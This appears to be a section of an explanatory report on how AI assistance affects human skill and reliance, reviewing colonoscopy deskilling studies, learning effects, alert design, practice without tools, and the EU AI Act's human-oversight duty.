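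Another objection is that two related measures did not fall significantly, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) considers hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The average number of adenomas per patient also fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, but the estimate was less precise. Advanced adenomas did stay at about six per 100 patients, but doctors who searched less carefully would probably miss small growths first, so patients may have lost little even if the loss of skill was real.

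### Norway and Japan found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, did not find the same effect in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
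|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, however, a fall of about five percentage points is within the margin of error. They had also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors had more than a year of extra practice by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

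Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference from the Polish results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. If so, the loss may come from a temporary habit of waiting for the software to point things out. This is plausible because an eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues found that doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when AI was on.

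A Japanese study fits this explanation less well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura and colleagues analysed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years at one hospital where doctors worked both with and without AI. The doctors' unaided detection did not decline, and those who had been good at finding adenomas became better. Ordinary experience could explain the improvement, since the study had no comparison group of similar doctors who worked entirely without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a favourable editorial, notes that some of the software's developers were on the study team.

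The overall effect of AI can be positive even if unaided skill suffers. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a randomised study of American veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose by four points in the hospitals that adopted AI and fell slightly in the others. Because whole hospitals went without the software, this comparison largely avoids the problem that Budzyń and colleagues identified.

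### Learners may have more to lose

People who use AI while learning a skill can fail to acquire it, an effect that studies of experienced workers can't detect. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which school pupils practised mathematics with unrestricted AI. They did better during practice but worse afterwards than pupils who had never had AI. A version of the AI that guided pupils through the problem largely avoided this harm. In another randomised experiment, programmers who had AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those without it.

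Medical training may not follow the same pattern. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with polyp-detection software did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study covered only six doctors. A box around a polyp may teach a trainee what polyps look like, whereas a finished answer to a mathematics problem lets a pupil skip the reasoning.

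### Fewer and ranked alerts

The best-tested remedy for ignored warnings is to interrupt people only for serious dangers. In *Improving Acceptance of Computerized Prescribing Alerts in Ambulatory Care* (Shah, Seger and colleagues, 2006), prescribing software showed 71% of its alerts without interrupting the doctor, and doctors accepted 67% of the alerts that did interrupt. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug interaction information. Doctors accepted all of the most serious alerts at the hospital that ranked alerts by severity, and 34% of them at the hospital that did not.

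A 100% acceptance rate probably means the software left doctors little choice, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways. Both studies measured what doctors did, not whether patients avoided harm. Removing alerts can be dangerous if some of them were correct, so a hospital that removes them should check what happens to the affected patients.

### Practice without the tool

In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors regularly work or train with AI switched off, and that hospitals separately measure their performance with and without it. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves skill in colonoscopy. The Polish doctors already worked without AI on many days, so occasional days without it may not be enough unless doctors use them to practise deliberately.

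Evidence from aviation is more encouraging. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), volunteers in a flight simulator supervised an automated engine monitor. After monitoring the engines themselves for ten minutes, they noticed more of the automation's later failures. The study showed better vigilance within one experiment, so it doesn't show how much practice a doctor needs over several years.

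### Inserted test cases and feedback on reliance

People who rarely see a tool fail have little reason to check it. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and telling screeners whether they noticed them. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested the idea on a decision aid by training 24 people to run a simulated process plant and letting some of them experience the aid's failures during training. That group later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others did, though still not completely.

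Test cases are easier to insert into a queue of scans than into ward work, where a false alarm would take a nurse away from patients. They must also resemble the tool's real mistakes, or people will learn to catch only the artificial ones.

A hospital could use the results to tell each doctor how often they accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. Penda Health's coaching on unresolved red flags was similar, but it encouraged clinicians to follow the software more, which helps only when the software is right. Feedback on reliance should count both kinds of error, so someone has to find out the correct answers.

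### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Overseers should also be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a human decision.

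This duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed it, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including some in courts and public services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

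Awareness may not be enough, since a course on evaluating AI output did not fully protect doctors in Pakistan from errors deliberately inserted into ChatGPT's advice. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They also point out that one form of oversight is taking over when the AI fails. Overseers can do that only if they can still do the job unaided, and Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test this.
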